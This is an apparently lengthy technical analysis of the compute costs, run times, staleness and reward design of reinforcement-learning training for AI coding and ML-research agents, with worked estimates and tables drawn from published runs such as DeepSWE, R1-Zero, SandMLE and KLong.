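The best-known calculation comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 500,000 tokens per episode, the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for its model Grok 4, and groups of 64 episodes:

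500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task

If a lab uses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400. Writers from Mechanize concluded that labs should pay a few thousand dollars to have a good task made, since a bad one wastes that much computation. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits from a high estimate.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed much lower. He put a long episode at $0.10 to $1 and thought a hard task might need 100 to 1,000 of them, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A reader of the organisation's blog replied that this estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, expecting around 100 steps of about 100 episodes each, or 10,000 in all.

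| Estimate or run | Cost per episode | Episodes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, one run | $7.50 | 64 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, five runs | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | $0.10–$1 | 100–1,000 | $10–$1,000 |
| The reader's count at Greenblatt's price | $0.10–$1 | 10,000 | $1,000–$10,000 |
| DeepSWE, Together AI | $0.31 | 23 | $7 |
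| Zhang and colleagues | $0.06–$0.14 | 20 | $1–$3 |
| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | $0.07 | 26 | $1.70 |

The $480 falls inside Greenblatt's range, even though the two estimates' prices per episode differ by a factor of 7.5 to 75. Greenblatt's larger number of episodes offsets the difference in price.

The reader's 10,000 episodes are almost certainly a whole run, which would normally contain many tasks. If each task is attempted four times per step, a step of 100 episodes covers 25 tasks. A single task would get all 10,000 episodes only if the lab trained on nothing else. Liu and colleagues trained on the same 160 tasks for up to 230 passes to see whether their software could make a model master them. Even then, each task got only about 1,150 episodes.

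The published runs used far fewer episodes per task than the 64 that Erdil and colleagues assume. The average was 20 for Zhang and colleagues, 23 for DeepSWE, 24 for Xu and colleagues and 26 for R1-Zero. Erdil and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 for their figure, but the R1 paper reports a group size of 16, meaning 16 episodes each time the model sees a task. With 16, their estimate for one run falls from $480 to $120, or to about $190 if the model sees each task 1.6 times, as R1-Zero did.

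Leading labs may well use more attempts than the open runs. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that harder tasks generally need more episodes because the model needs more chances to succeed at all. They also report that labs buy a simulated website once and reuse it to train later models, so it is reasonable to count several runs per task.

Erdil and colleagues defend using the API price per token as an opportunity cost, because a GPU that generates training episodes could instead earn $15 per million tokens from customers. This argument applies to a lab that turns customers away for lack of GPUs, but not to GPUs that would otherwise stand idle. A lab that wants to know what its hardware costs should leave the profit margin out of the price.

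The size of the margin depends on the comparison. At the speed LMSYS measured and $3.49 per GPU-hour, a million output tokens cost about $0.35, one forty-third of the Grok 4 price. However, Grok 4 may need more computation per token, and training is much less efficient than serving customers.

The published runs allow a more realistic comparison. Together AI evaluated DeepSWE with a limit of 64,000 tokens per episode. If training used the same limit, the run cost at least $4.90 per million tokens. The same method gives at least $1.70 for R1-Zero. Both figures are minimums because many episodes end before the limit. On these estimates, the API price is at most three times the training cost for DeepSWE and nine times for R1-Zero, well below the earlier ratio of 43.

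The calculation also prices the whole transcript as output. Much of a coding transcript consists of files and test results that the model only reads, and providers charge less for these input tokens. If four fifths of the 500,000 tokens were input, roughly the share in the runs that Gao and colleagues profiled, the output would cost $1.50 instead of $7.50. The input tokens would add to that, and they cost much more without a cache.

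The figure of 500,000 tokens per episode was a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues put the average transcript at about 20,000 tokens on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and around 100,000 on the hardest training tasks they knew of. They got to 500,000 by extending a trend of fivefold growth per year for one more year. Even at the Grok 4 price, an episode of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50, which is close to the top of Greenblatt's range.

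The open training runs of 2026 haven't used transcripts as long as 500,000 tokens. Arctic-SWE limits them to 131,072 tokens, and the code repair training in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* limits them to 98,304. Outside training, the average request in the *Athanor* campaign included about 550,000 tokens of history, but those agents worked for days. An ordinary bug fix needs far fewer tokens.

At the per-token training costs of R1-Zero and DeepSWE, an episode of 100,000 tokens would cost at least $0.17 to $0.49, and one of 500,000 tokens at least $0.80 to $2.50. Greenblatt's price is therefore consistent with the cost of coding episodes in published runs, but is probably too low for an episode of half a million tokens on a large model. The $7.50 is plausible only for a lab that could have sold the same GPU time to customers.

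### Ratios between the four kinds of episode

The table uses R1-Zero for mathematics and DeepSWE for coding because their models do a similar amount of computation per token. For Kaggle-style tasks, it uses 1 to 10 GPU-hours, which is probably what a full MLE-bench episode takes on an H100.

For replication, the low end is one hour of work and 2.3 GPU-hours for the judge. The high end is 12 hours of work, a 12-hour rerun and the same 2.3 GPU-hours for the judge.

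| Kind of episode | GPU-hours | Compared with mathematics | Compared with coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.019 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Coding agent | 0.09 | 5 | 1 |
| Kaggle-style ML engineering | 1–10 | 50–500 | 11–110 |
| Full replication | 3–26 | 170–1,400 | 37–290 |

These ratios are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. The high end for replication is too high because it counts A10 hours as H100 hours. The two ML rows leave out weight updates, which the other rows include, but this makes little difference because an entire DeepSWE episode, including its share of the updates, took only 5.4 minutes.

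The gap is much wider for the smaller coding models. Ten GPU-hours is enough to run about 800 to 1,000 Arctic-SWE episodes, or about 6,000 of the episodes that Xu and colleagues ran. A lab that trains a small model on ML research therefore saves compute on inference but not on the experiments.

The ratio shrinks as models write more before they answer. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Coding episodes can also grow in number of steps. The DeepSWE agent took more and more steps while writing less in each.

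Suppose that an ML research episode takes 9 GPU-hours of experiments and 1 GPU-hour of inference, and that a mathematics episode takes 0.019 GPU-hours, nearly all of which grows with the length of the answer. If the amount of text grows by a factor *k* in both, the ratio becomes

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{9 + k}{0.019\,k}$$

| Growth in text | Ratio if only mathematics episodes grow | Ratio if both grow |
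|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | 530 |
| 10 times | 53 | 100 |
| 100 times | 5 | 57 |

When both grow, the ratio levels off at about 53, because the experiments then add little to the cost and the ratio depends almost entirely on the difference in the amount of text. At the fivefold yearly growth that Erdil and colleagues assume, text would grow tenfold in about 17 months. GPU time would probably grow more slowly because hardware and software also improve. In the Arctic-SWE run, for example, the update time was halved.

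All of this assumes that the experiments stay the same size. A lab that uses its better models to take on larger research tasks will also pay for longer training jobs on more GPUs, so the ratio could hold steady or rise.

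## Working out how long a training run takes

With enough money, a lab can run thousands of episodes at once, but the steps of on-policy training still have to follow one another. The whole run therefore has a minimum length:

**run time ≥ steps × (longest episode in the step + one weight update)**

Even without counting the time for updates, 100 steps take 50 days with 12-hour episodes and 100 days with 24-hour ones. As in the worked example, extra GPUs don't shorten the run once every episode has all the GPUs it needs. The lab could use the extra GPUs for a larger batch, which makes each update more reliable, but each step would take just as long.

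| Steps | 1-hour episodes | 12-hour episodes | 24-hour episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| 200, as in DeepSWE | 8 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 1,000, as in *CUA-Gym* | 42 days | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,400, as in R1-Zero | 1.2 years | 14 years | 28 years |

R1-Zero completed its 10,400 steps in 198 hours because each took little more than a minute. No lab could run that many steps if each had to wait for day-long episodes. A lab that trains on ML research has to accept a few hundred steps at most, shorten the episodes, or update the model without waiting for them to finish.

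### Stragglers

The minimum run time depends on the longest episode in each step, which can take much longer than the average episode, whereas the cost depends on the average. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex used an average of 53 minutes of its ten-hour limit. If every episode took 53 minutes, 100 steps would take less than four days, but they would take 42 days if one episode in each step ran to the limit.

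In a large batch, at least one episode is likely to run to the time limit. If each episode has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one that does. If the chance is 5%, the batch is almost certain to contain one. In synchronous training, each step waits for all its episodes to finish, so the run time estimate should use the time limit, even though the cost estimate uses the average episode length.

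Stragglers already delay training on coding tasks. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes several runs with large open models in which the GPUs that updated the weights spent between 30% and 74% of their time waiting for usable episodes. In one run, a single episode took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. In synchronous training with 12-hour episodes and ten-minute updates, these GPUs would wait 98.6% of the time, so a lab would want to use them for the agents' experiments between updates.

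A common remedy is oversampling, which means starting more episodes than the batch needs and keeping the ones that finish first. In one of their runs, Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the episodes. In ML research, discarding that share would waste at least 60% of the experiment GPU-hours if all the episodes start together on one GPU each and the discarded ones are simply unfinished, because each discarded episode has run at least as long as any episode in the batch. The discarded episodes are also the slow ones, which may contain the most serious experiments.

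### Updating the model while episodes run

Asynchronous training avoids the wait. Some GPUs run episodes continuously, and others update the weights whenever a batch of finished episodes is ready. The model that produced an episode may then be several versions old when training uses it. The number of updates an episode misses, its staleness, follows from two durations:

**staleness = episode length ÷ time between updates**

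If the model is updated every 2.4 hours, a 12-hour episode that starts with the newest model ends five updates behind. At R1-Zero's pace of one update every 68 seconds, it would end more than 600 updates behind.

The time between updates depends on how many episodes run at once. If 640 episodes of 12 hours each are always in progress, about 53 finish per hour, and a batch of 128 fills in 2.4 hours. Staleness therefore also equals the number of episodes in progress divided by the batch size, here 640 ÷ 128 = 5. The run time becomes

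**run time ≈ steps × average episode length ÷ staleness**

| Episodes in progress | Time between updates | Staleness | Time for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12 hours | 1 | 50 days |
| 640 | 2.4 hours | 5 | 10 days |
| 1,024 | 1.5 hours | 8 | 6 days |
| 2,048 | 45 minutes | 16 | 3 days |

More GPUs shorten this kind of run but make the episodes staler. The total is about 154,000 GPU-hours in every row if each episode holds one GPU, so a lab with only 128 GPUs still needs 50 days. Its only gain is that a slow episode no longer holds up the others. A lab with 12,800 GPUs could run all the episodes at once and finish in little more than half a day, but every episode would come from the untrained starting model.

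The software can also load new weights into the model during an episode. Chen and colleagues credit this technique, the in-flight weight update, to the PipelineRL system and describe it as the usual method in open-source training. The first tokens of an episode are then stale, but the last come from an almost current model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) defines an episode's staleness as the average over its tokens and splits it into two parts, one from updates made while the model is writing and one from updates made while the finished episode waits in the queue. If the agent writes at a steady rate, the first part is half the figure in the table, so a 12-hour episode with updates every 2.4 hours has an average staleness of 2.5 before any wait in the queue. Each update made during that wait adds 1.

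When the model changes partway through an episode, the new version takes over the old one's files, half-finished code and running experiments. This is a bigger drawback in research than in mathematics. In ML research, the new model might take over an eight-hour training job that it would never have started. Chen and colleagues saw the problem in a system that paused slow coding episodes and resumed them after an update. The current model was then rewarded for episodes it had only partly produced, and they suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate.

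The system also deleted its cache whenever it paused an episode, but this adds little compute here. At the speed LMSYS measured, reprocessing half a million tokens takes about 0.02 GPU-hours.

### How much staleness training tolerates

The evidence comes almost entirely from small models and mathematics problems, and the results differ widely. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, offer the best explanation of why. They argue that a count of missed updates is an incomplete measure, because what harms training is how far the weights have moved, and that also depends on the learning rate, the size of each update. They trained two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using ordinary GRPO without any correction for stale data. The model that wrote the answers received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Both sizes gave the same pattern:

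| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapse | Collapse | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Stable |
| 32 | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| Update at which collapse began | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

A collapse is a sudden, severe drop in the reward. Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the interval, which is the number of updates between refreshes. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, so doubling the interval meant halving the learning rate. With an interval of 32, the larger model remained stable for about 1,400 updates at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or lower.

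The timing of the collapse, however, depended only on the learning rate, not on the interval. Many of the unstable runs improved before they failed, so a rising reward early on doesn't show that a setting is safe. The timing matters for ML research because its runs are short. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, even the unstable Llama runs lasted 160 updates, so a run of 100 would have ended before the collapse. A lab can't rely on that figure, since a third model, Qwen3-8B, lasted twice as long at the same rates, and another model might fail sooner.

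Lowering the learning rate to tolerate more staleness can cancel the time saved. If progress per update is proportional to the learning rate, doubling the staleness and halving the learning rate to compensate halves the time between updates but doubles the number of updates needed. The run takes as long as before and needs twice as many episodes. Asynchrony saves time only if training is stable at the learning rate the lab would have chosen anyway.

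Modified training methods seem to tolerate much older data. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored between 46.3% and 46.6% on mathematics tests whether it refreshed its data every 8 updates or every 128. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that, in runs of 4,096 updates, performance held steady as the interval between refreshes grew from 512 to 2,048 updates, and fell only when the model never refreshed its data.

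Other results are less encouraging. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates per batch of answers from 4 to 16 lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy under every algorithm tested. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points to uneven staleness, with a few answers much older than the rest. GRPO sets a single limit on how much an update can change the model's probabilities, which is then too strict for the fresh answers or too loose for the old ones. The paper proposes tightening the limit as staleness increases.

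Episodes from older versions of the model can also look worse than they are. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of answers from the current model were correct, compared with 55.6% from the previous version. The difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives, and the older answers were 47% longer. In ML research, the stalest episodes would be the ones with the longest experiments, and a lab with a strict limit on staleness would discard these after paying for them.

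Chen and colleagues allowed a maximum staleness of 16 in two of their coding runs. Neither run shows that 16 is harmless, because the tasks were too easy in one and too hard in the other for the reward to improve much. The evidence supports planning for a staleness of about 8 and testing 16 before relying on it. In a run of 100 updates, an episode with a staleness of 16 comes from a model that is out of date by about a sixth of the training, a far larger share than in a run of several thousand updates.

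### Start-up and per-action delays

An agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that software must start before each episode and remove afterwards. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much time this takes, excluding the language model and the scoring. One extra second per episode adds 278 hours of machine time over a million episodes. An extra tenth of a second per action adds 4,167 hours over the same number of episodes, if each has 150 actions.

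Researchers at Daytona, a company that sells hosted sandboxes, compared four ways of running the same fixed commands: single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers under the cluster manager Kubernetes, and virtual machines in the cloud. A hosted sandbox started fastest. For a trivial command, the slowest system took up to 110 times as long as the fastest to start from nothing. When the agent had to download a code repository, apply a change and run the tests, the gap between the hosted sandbox and the cloud machine shrank to a factor of 1.9. An episode of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 seconds on the slowest.

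These delays matter for short coding episodes, some of which use only 5 or 6 GPU-seconds. In a 12-hour research episode, a 19-second difference is 0.04% of the time. Over 12,800 episodes, it adds up to 68 hours of machine time, compared with about 154,000 GPU-hours for the episodes themselves.

Rare long delays are a bigger risk than typical ones. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 coding episodes at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour to start. The team had exceeded its provider's account limits, and the provider fixed the problem by raising those limits. In synchronous training, one hour-long delay per step would total 100 hours over 100 steps, or about four days, during which the other episodes' GPUs might sit idle.

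### The bias against slow experiments

Systems that don't wait for every episode can also change what the model learns. Yang and colleagues, whose model learned to prefer programs that finished in under a second, explain this with a short derivation. Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes program *x*, let Δt<sub>x</sub> be the program's running time, and let *T* be the length of the training period. They estimate the number of finished runs of *x* as

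$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

Each finished run contributes its advantage, *A<sub>x</sub>*, multiplied by the direction in which the weights must change to make the program more likely. The total contribution is

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\nabla \log \pi(x)\,A_x$$

A program that takes twice as long finishes half as often, so its share of the gradient is half as large, even if its score is just as good. Suppose a 10-minute program and a 20-minute program each receive 20 hours of machine time. The first finishes 120 times and the second 60 times. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues multiply each contribution by the running time, which cancels Δt<sub>x</sub>. Both programs then have the same total weight, since 120 × 10 = 60 × 20. In practice, the team divides the running times by the batch average so that the updates don't become too large.

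The estimate of *n<sub>x</sub>* is correct if each program receives a share of machine time equal to its probability, but some asynchronous systems don't divide time this way. If each machine picks a program at random, runs it to the end and then picks another, two equally likely programs finish equally often in the long run, however long they take. Weighting by duration would then give the slower one too much weight. Yang and colleagues also prove that the weighted gradient points in the right direction, but their proof assumes the inverse relation between frequency and duration.

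The bias in their own algorithm comes from a cut-off. The software starts more programs than it needs and updates the weights as soon as enough have finished. If it starts 256 programs, half of them fast and half slow, and needs 128, the batch could contain only fast ones, and weighting can't restore the missing slow results. A lab that oversamples research episodes should therefore check how many slow ones end up in the batch before it relies on weighting to correct the bias.

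### Training on 12 Kaggle tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 12 MLE-bench tasks. They chose tasks on which the untrained model could already produce a valid submission. Each task had its own training run, which took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. All 12 runs together would take roughly 2,300 to 6,900 GPU-hours.

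The agent was much simpler than those in the benchmark records. It wrote a plan and a complete program in a single generation of at most 1,024 tokens. It started from scratch in half of the attempts and received an earlier solution to improve in the rest. Two of the better programs it found ran for 115 and 281 seconds, so these episodes took minutes instead of hours.

The reward included partial credit so that a program that crashed on its last line would score better than one that crashed on its first. An untrained copy of the model inserted print statements into the code to mark milestones such as loading the data. A complete failure scored −10, each milestone added 0.1, and a valid submission received its actual test score.

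After training, the small model's best scores were on average 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a strong harness, and it beat all the larger models in the comparison on 8 of the 12 tasks. The comparison favours the trained model because its result was the best of 128 attempts by test score, which had also been its reward during training. An ordinary MLE-bench agent has to choose its submission without seeing that score. On a task about predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, the trained model's best of 128 attempts scored 0.663, but its best of eight scored 0.621, below Claude's 0.627.

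Weighting by duration improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85% over ordinary training, compared with 22% for partial credit. Running times still fell during training, partly because good programs for these tasks tend to be fast. But with the weighting, the model also found slower, better methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

Each model was tested on the one task it was trained on, so the experiment can't show whether a model becomes better at ML engineering in general. Yang and colleagues left it to future work to train one agent on several tasks and test it on new ones.

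### Charging for time on purpose

Tian and Yang take the opposite approach and make the model pay for the time it uses. Their method replaces the score with a relative reward:

**relative reward = reward − rate × duration**

The rate is an estimate, based on past attempts, of how much reward the agent could earn per second by using its time well. Suppose the best program so far scores 0.80 in 100 seconds, a rate of 0.008 per second. Its relative reward is 0.80 − (0.008 × 100) = 0. A program that scores 0.85 in 400 seconds gets 0.85 − (0.008 × 400) = −2.35, because the agent could have run the first program four times in that time and collected 3.20.

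Penalizing a program for the time it takes creates an incentive to fail quickly. If a crash simply earned no points, a program that stopped on its first line would incur almost no time penalty and could outscore a genuine attempt. Tian and Yang therefore give every failure the penalty for the full time limit and subtract a further 10 points.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 22 of the easier MLE-bench tasks, again with a separate run for each task. Each program could run for up to ten minutes, or 20 on four of the tasks. Each step had 128 programs, but the hardware could run only 16 at a time, so a step would take 80 minutes if every program ran for ten minutes. With 256 CPU cores and 2 TB of memory, all 128 could have run at once.

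Tian and Yang report a 19.2% improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran 128 chains of successive attempts per task, in which the agent kept revising earlier solutions, and compared the two methods' average scores after the same total running time. They then dropped the tasks with the highest and lowest improvement and averaged the improvement on the other 20. The 19.2% therefore measures the gain in average score within a fixed running time, not whether the best program the method eventually finds is better.

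The second experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 (lower is better) as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The trained model proposed changes to the training script, and a much stronger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote the code. Here the reported margin of 85.7% is how much further the loss fell below 3.28 in the same time. If the ordinary method had reached 3.270, which is 0.010 below 3.28, a gap 85.7% larger would mean a loss of about 3.261.

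That result is based on two repetitions of ten steps each. The baseline was also rewarded for finishing quickly, so the experiment compares two ways of penalizing time and can't show what happens without a penalty. It does show how much compute is needed when episodes are real training jobs. Each step had 64 attempts, each using eight A100s for up to 25 minutes, so ten steps could use up to about 2,100 GPU-hours for the experiments alone. With five groups of eight GPUs, these experiments could take more than two days.

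The right treatment of time depends on what the lab wants from the trained model. If it wants the best result regardless of running time, slow programs should count in proportion to their probability. Weighting by duration helps when the software loses slow results in roughly the proportion the derivation assumes, and no correction is needed if the system waits for every episode.

Penalizing the agent for time is right when speed is part of the task, as in the speedrun, or when the agent will later work under a tight compute budget. The reward-rate formula also assumes that rewards from repeated attempts add up. In most research they don't, since four models with an accuracy of 0.80 are no substitute for one with 0.85. A lab could avoid this assumption and still encourage the agent to save some compute by setting a lower, fixed penalty per GPU-hour, based on how much the lab values an improvement.

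A time limit also penalizes running time, though crudely. Under a ten-minute limit with a penalty for failure, a program that takes 599 seconds loses nothing for its time, while one that takes 601 seconds loses its entire reward. A model trained this way will learn to avoid experiments that come close to the limit, even if nobody intended to discourage them.

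## Making each episode cheaper, and what is lost

A lab that wants more research episodes from the same GPUs has to shorten the experiments or run fewer of them for each score. Researchers have tried shrinking the datasets, stopping episodes early, and training on one step at a time.

### Tasks with tiny datasets

Zhou and colleagues at Meta built SandMLE, which generates small Kaggle-style tasks for reinforcement learning. They started from 60 MLE-bench tasks that average about 4.1 million examples. The generated tasks have only 50 to 200 examples each.

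SandMLE has language models write new tasks. Cutting down the original datasets would have been simpler, but it would have changed the test sets, so new results would no longer have been comparable with the human scores on the leaderboards. One model reduces an original task to an abstract description, moves it to a different subject and makes up a rule that links the data to the correct answers. Another writes a program that generates data according to the rule and trains a few methods of increasing strength, whose scores become the thresholds for medals. Other models write the scoring script and the task description.

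In one case, a task about recognizing animals in photographs became one about road damage in blurred pictures from a moving vehicle. The new task has 147 artificial images, and the correct label depends on measurable properties such as the share of pixels on an edge. Automatic checks rejected 288 of the first 1,200 tasks, and the team used 848 of the remaining 912 for training.

To measure the time saved, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash write solutions to both kinds of task. The average running time fell from 196.17 seconds on the original tasks to 14.31 seconds on the small ones, a factor of 13.7, although the datasets were smaller by a factor of about 30,000. Most of the 14 seconds probably goes to work that hardly depends on the amount of data, such as loading software libraries, so even smaller datasets would save little more time.

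The training run had 100 steps, a batch size of 16 and groups of four episodes, with up to 20 turns per episode and one H200 per task. If the batch size is the number of tasks per step, the run had 6,400 episodes (100 × 16 × 4). The table assumes that the agent runs a program on every turn and that its programs take as long to run as Gemini's.

| | Small datasets | Original datasets |
|---|---|---|
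| One program | 14.31 seconds | 196.17 seconds |
| One episode of 20 programs | 4.8 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 6,400 episodes | 509 GPU-hours | 6,975 GPU-hours |
| Rent at $3.49 per GPU-hour | $1,800 | $24,300 |
| 100 steps on 64 GPUs | 8 hours | 4.5 days |

The GPU-hours in the table do not include inference or weight updates. If the batch size counts episodes, the GPU-hours fall to a quarter. They could also be higher than the table shows, because a trained model may write slower programs than Gemini. But the software stopped any program after 90 seconds, so the experiments could not have taken more than 3,200 GPU-hours.

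At 0.08 GPU-hours, the experiments in one of these episodes cost slightly less than an entire DeepSWE coding episode.

### Whether full-size training is infeasible

Zhou and colleagues call on-policy training on whole episodes "infeasible" when each program takes minutes to run, but their own average doesn't justify the word. The table gives 6,975 GPU-hours and 4.5 days, less than the 9,216 GPU-hours over six days that Together AI used for DeepSWE. Zhou and colleagues also promise thousands of updates in the time that a handful of steps used to take, but a speedup of 13.7 allows fewer than 70 steps in the time that five used to take.

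Slow programs are a better reason to use small datasets. An average of 196 seconds could include a few programs that run for hours, and these would delay every synchronous step. In the final tests on real Kaggle tasks, a single program could run for four hours. On the small tasks, the 90-second limit means that 20 programs take at most 30 minutes in total, and 100 steps take at most 50 hours.

A lab could also limit running time on the original tasks. With a limit of ten minutes per program, 100 steps would take at most 14 days and use at most 21,000 GPU-hours for experiments. A large company could afford that, but most university groups could not. This limit would also interfere with the agent's work more than the 90-second limit on the small tasks, because it is only three times the average running time rather than six. Small datasets therefore make this training much cheaper and more predictable,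 but a well-funded lab could manage without them.

SandMLE leaves an episode out of the weight update if one of its programs exceeds the time limit. The model avoids the penalty it would get if the slow program counted as a failure, but if the program was a good idea, the model can't learn that either. The lab still pays for the episode.

### What the small tasks taught

The team tested the trained models on 22 real Kaggle tasks with full-size datasets. Each task is worth 4.5 percentage points, so the results are easier to read as medal counts. The middle column shows models trained to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the 60 original tasks.

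| Model | Untrained | Imitating Claude | Trained with SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The paper reports relative improvements of 20.3% to 66.9% over imitation. This amounts to one more medal for each of the two larger models and two more for the smallest, differences small enough that they can easily be due to luck.

Other results make it more likely that the gain is real. The 30-billion-parameter model produced valid submissions on all 22 tasks after training, up from 15. The team also tested the two larger models on a separate set of 62 Kaggle tasks, using two harnesses not used in training. The average score, which measures how many human competitors a submission beats, rose in all four combinations of model and harness. The largest gain was from 29.1 to 38.6 and the smallest from 37.7 to 37.9. So the agents learned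 something from artificial tasks with 150 examples that also works on real tasks, though part of it was how to finish with a valid file.

But small tasks have noisier scores. If 30 of 150 examples form the test set, each one is worth 3.3 points of accuracy. For a program with a true accuracy of 70%, the score on such a test would have a standard error of about 8 points. One of two similar programs could then win a medal by luck, and training would reinforce it. A larger test set would help and add little computing time, because making predictions is usually much faster than training.

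### Time limits that grow during training

A lab can also leave the task unchanged and stop the agent early. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to replicate papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they limited episodes to two hours at first, then four, then six. When the time is up, a judge scores whatever code the agent has written. If every stage has the same number of episodes, the average limit is four hours, a third of a 12-hour attempt.

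Early in training, the agent probably loses little by stopping sooner, since even o1 made little progress on PaperBench after the first hour.

Even the shortened episodes were too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the team split each episode into overlapping pieces. Every piece begins with the instructions and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a stretch of the later work. All pieces of an episode receive the same score, and the training method subtracts the average over all pieces in the group to get each piece's advantage. If a group has two episodes with equally many pieces, and they score 0.6 and 0.4, each piece of the first has an advantage of +0.1 and each piece of the second −0.1. The training therefore discourages good early work when a later mistake pulls the episode's score below the average.

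The common time limit created a new bottleneck. Most episodes ended at the same moment, so the judge received hundreds of requests at once, and the GPUs that ran the agent sat idle until the judge finished. The KLong software now uses this time to begin episodes for the next step, and carries unfinished ones over. This keeps the GPUs busy but has the same drawbacks as updating the weights during an episode. A priority queue lets the judge score test episodes before training episodes, so an overloaded judge doesn't distort the measured progress.

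For training, the team replaced PaperBench's official judge, o3-mini, with the open model gpt-oss-120b. This saved money and kept the agent from learning to tailor its work to the judge that would later test it. The two judges ranked three models in the same order, but the open model, using machine-written requirements, gave higher scores. For example, it gave GPT-5 61 instead of 52.

The team tested KLong on the 20 PaperBench papers after each stage:

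| Training so far | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 | |
| Imitating Claude's long episodes | 55.92 | +17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | +1.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | +1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | +3.94 |

The 6.67% gain that the paper reports from reinforcement learning is a difference of 6.67 points, less than half of what imitation had contributed. Between the start and end of reinforcement learning, the score rose on 14 papers and fell on six, and the average gain has a standard error of about 3 points. The total gain is therefore probably real, but the gains from individual stages are too small to interpret. On one paper, the score fell from 43 to 1, then rose to 36.

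If each stage continued from the one before, it added more training as well as a longer time limit. Only a comparison with the same number of episodes at a constant limit could separate the two effects. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test with an agent that does research on the web. Its main run limited tool calls instead of hours and raised the limit to 75 as training progressed. A run that allowed 75 calls from the start did no better early on than one that allowed 25, and then got worse. This supports starting with short episodes, but the decline may have another cause, because the run that started at 75 kept learning from a stronger model, which the main run did only briefly.

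Liu and colleagues don't report the total GPU-hours for KLong. In a test example they print, the agent has a CPU but no GPU and is told that nobody will run the code during grading. If the training episodes worked the same way, their experiments used no GPU time, and the lab paid for inference, judging and weight updates. Much of the saving would then come from leaving out experiments that need a GPU, and a time limit alone would not exclude those.

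The tests used the code-only version of PaperBench, so KLong's score measures how well it writes code that looks right to a judge. On the 22 Kaggle tasks, where the code has to work, reinforcement learning raised the number of medals from one to two.

A short limit also changes which part of the work the agent practises. In one episode plotted in the KLong paper, the agent takes many quick turns early, when it reads and writes code, and fewer later, when it runs long experiments, so a two-hour limit mainly cuts off the experiments.

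### Training on single steps

A full episode may contain 20 experiments but produces only one score. In single-step training, the software stores the task, the current code and the results so far from an unfinished episode. The model generates only the next step, which the software runs and scores immediately.

Suppose a group has eight episodes with 20 experiments each. The lab runs 160 experiments and gets eight scores to compare. If each episode is instead a single step with one experiment, the same 160 experiments produce 160 scores, or 20 groups of eight. The experiments take as long as before.

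Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, derive their version from the ordinary goal of reinforcement learning, which they write as a sum over states:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{s} d^{\pi_\theta}(s) \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s, a)$$

Here *d(s)* is how often the agent reaches state *s*, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it then takes step *a*, and *R* is the reward for that step. Sampling from *d* is slow because the agent has to carry out all the earlier steps to reach a state. ML-Agent replaces *d* with a fixed set of states that another agent reached. That agent used GPT-4o-mini and produced 10,000 episodes, of at most 15 steps and 30 minutes each, on nine quick tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate these episodes and then practised single steps from 10,000 of their states.

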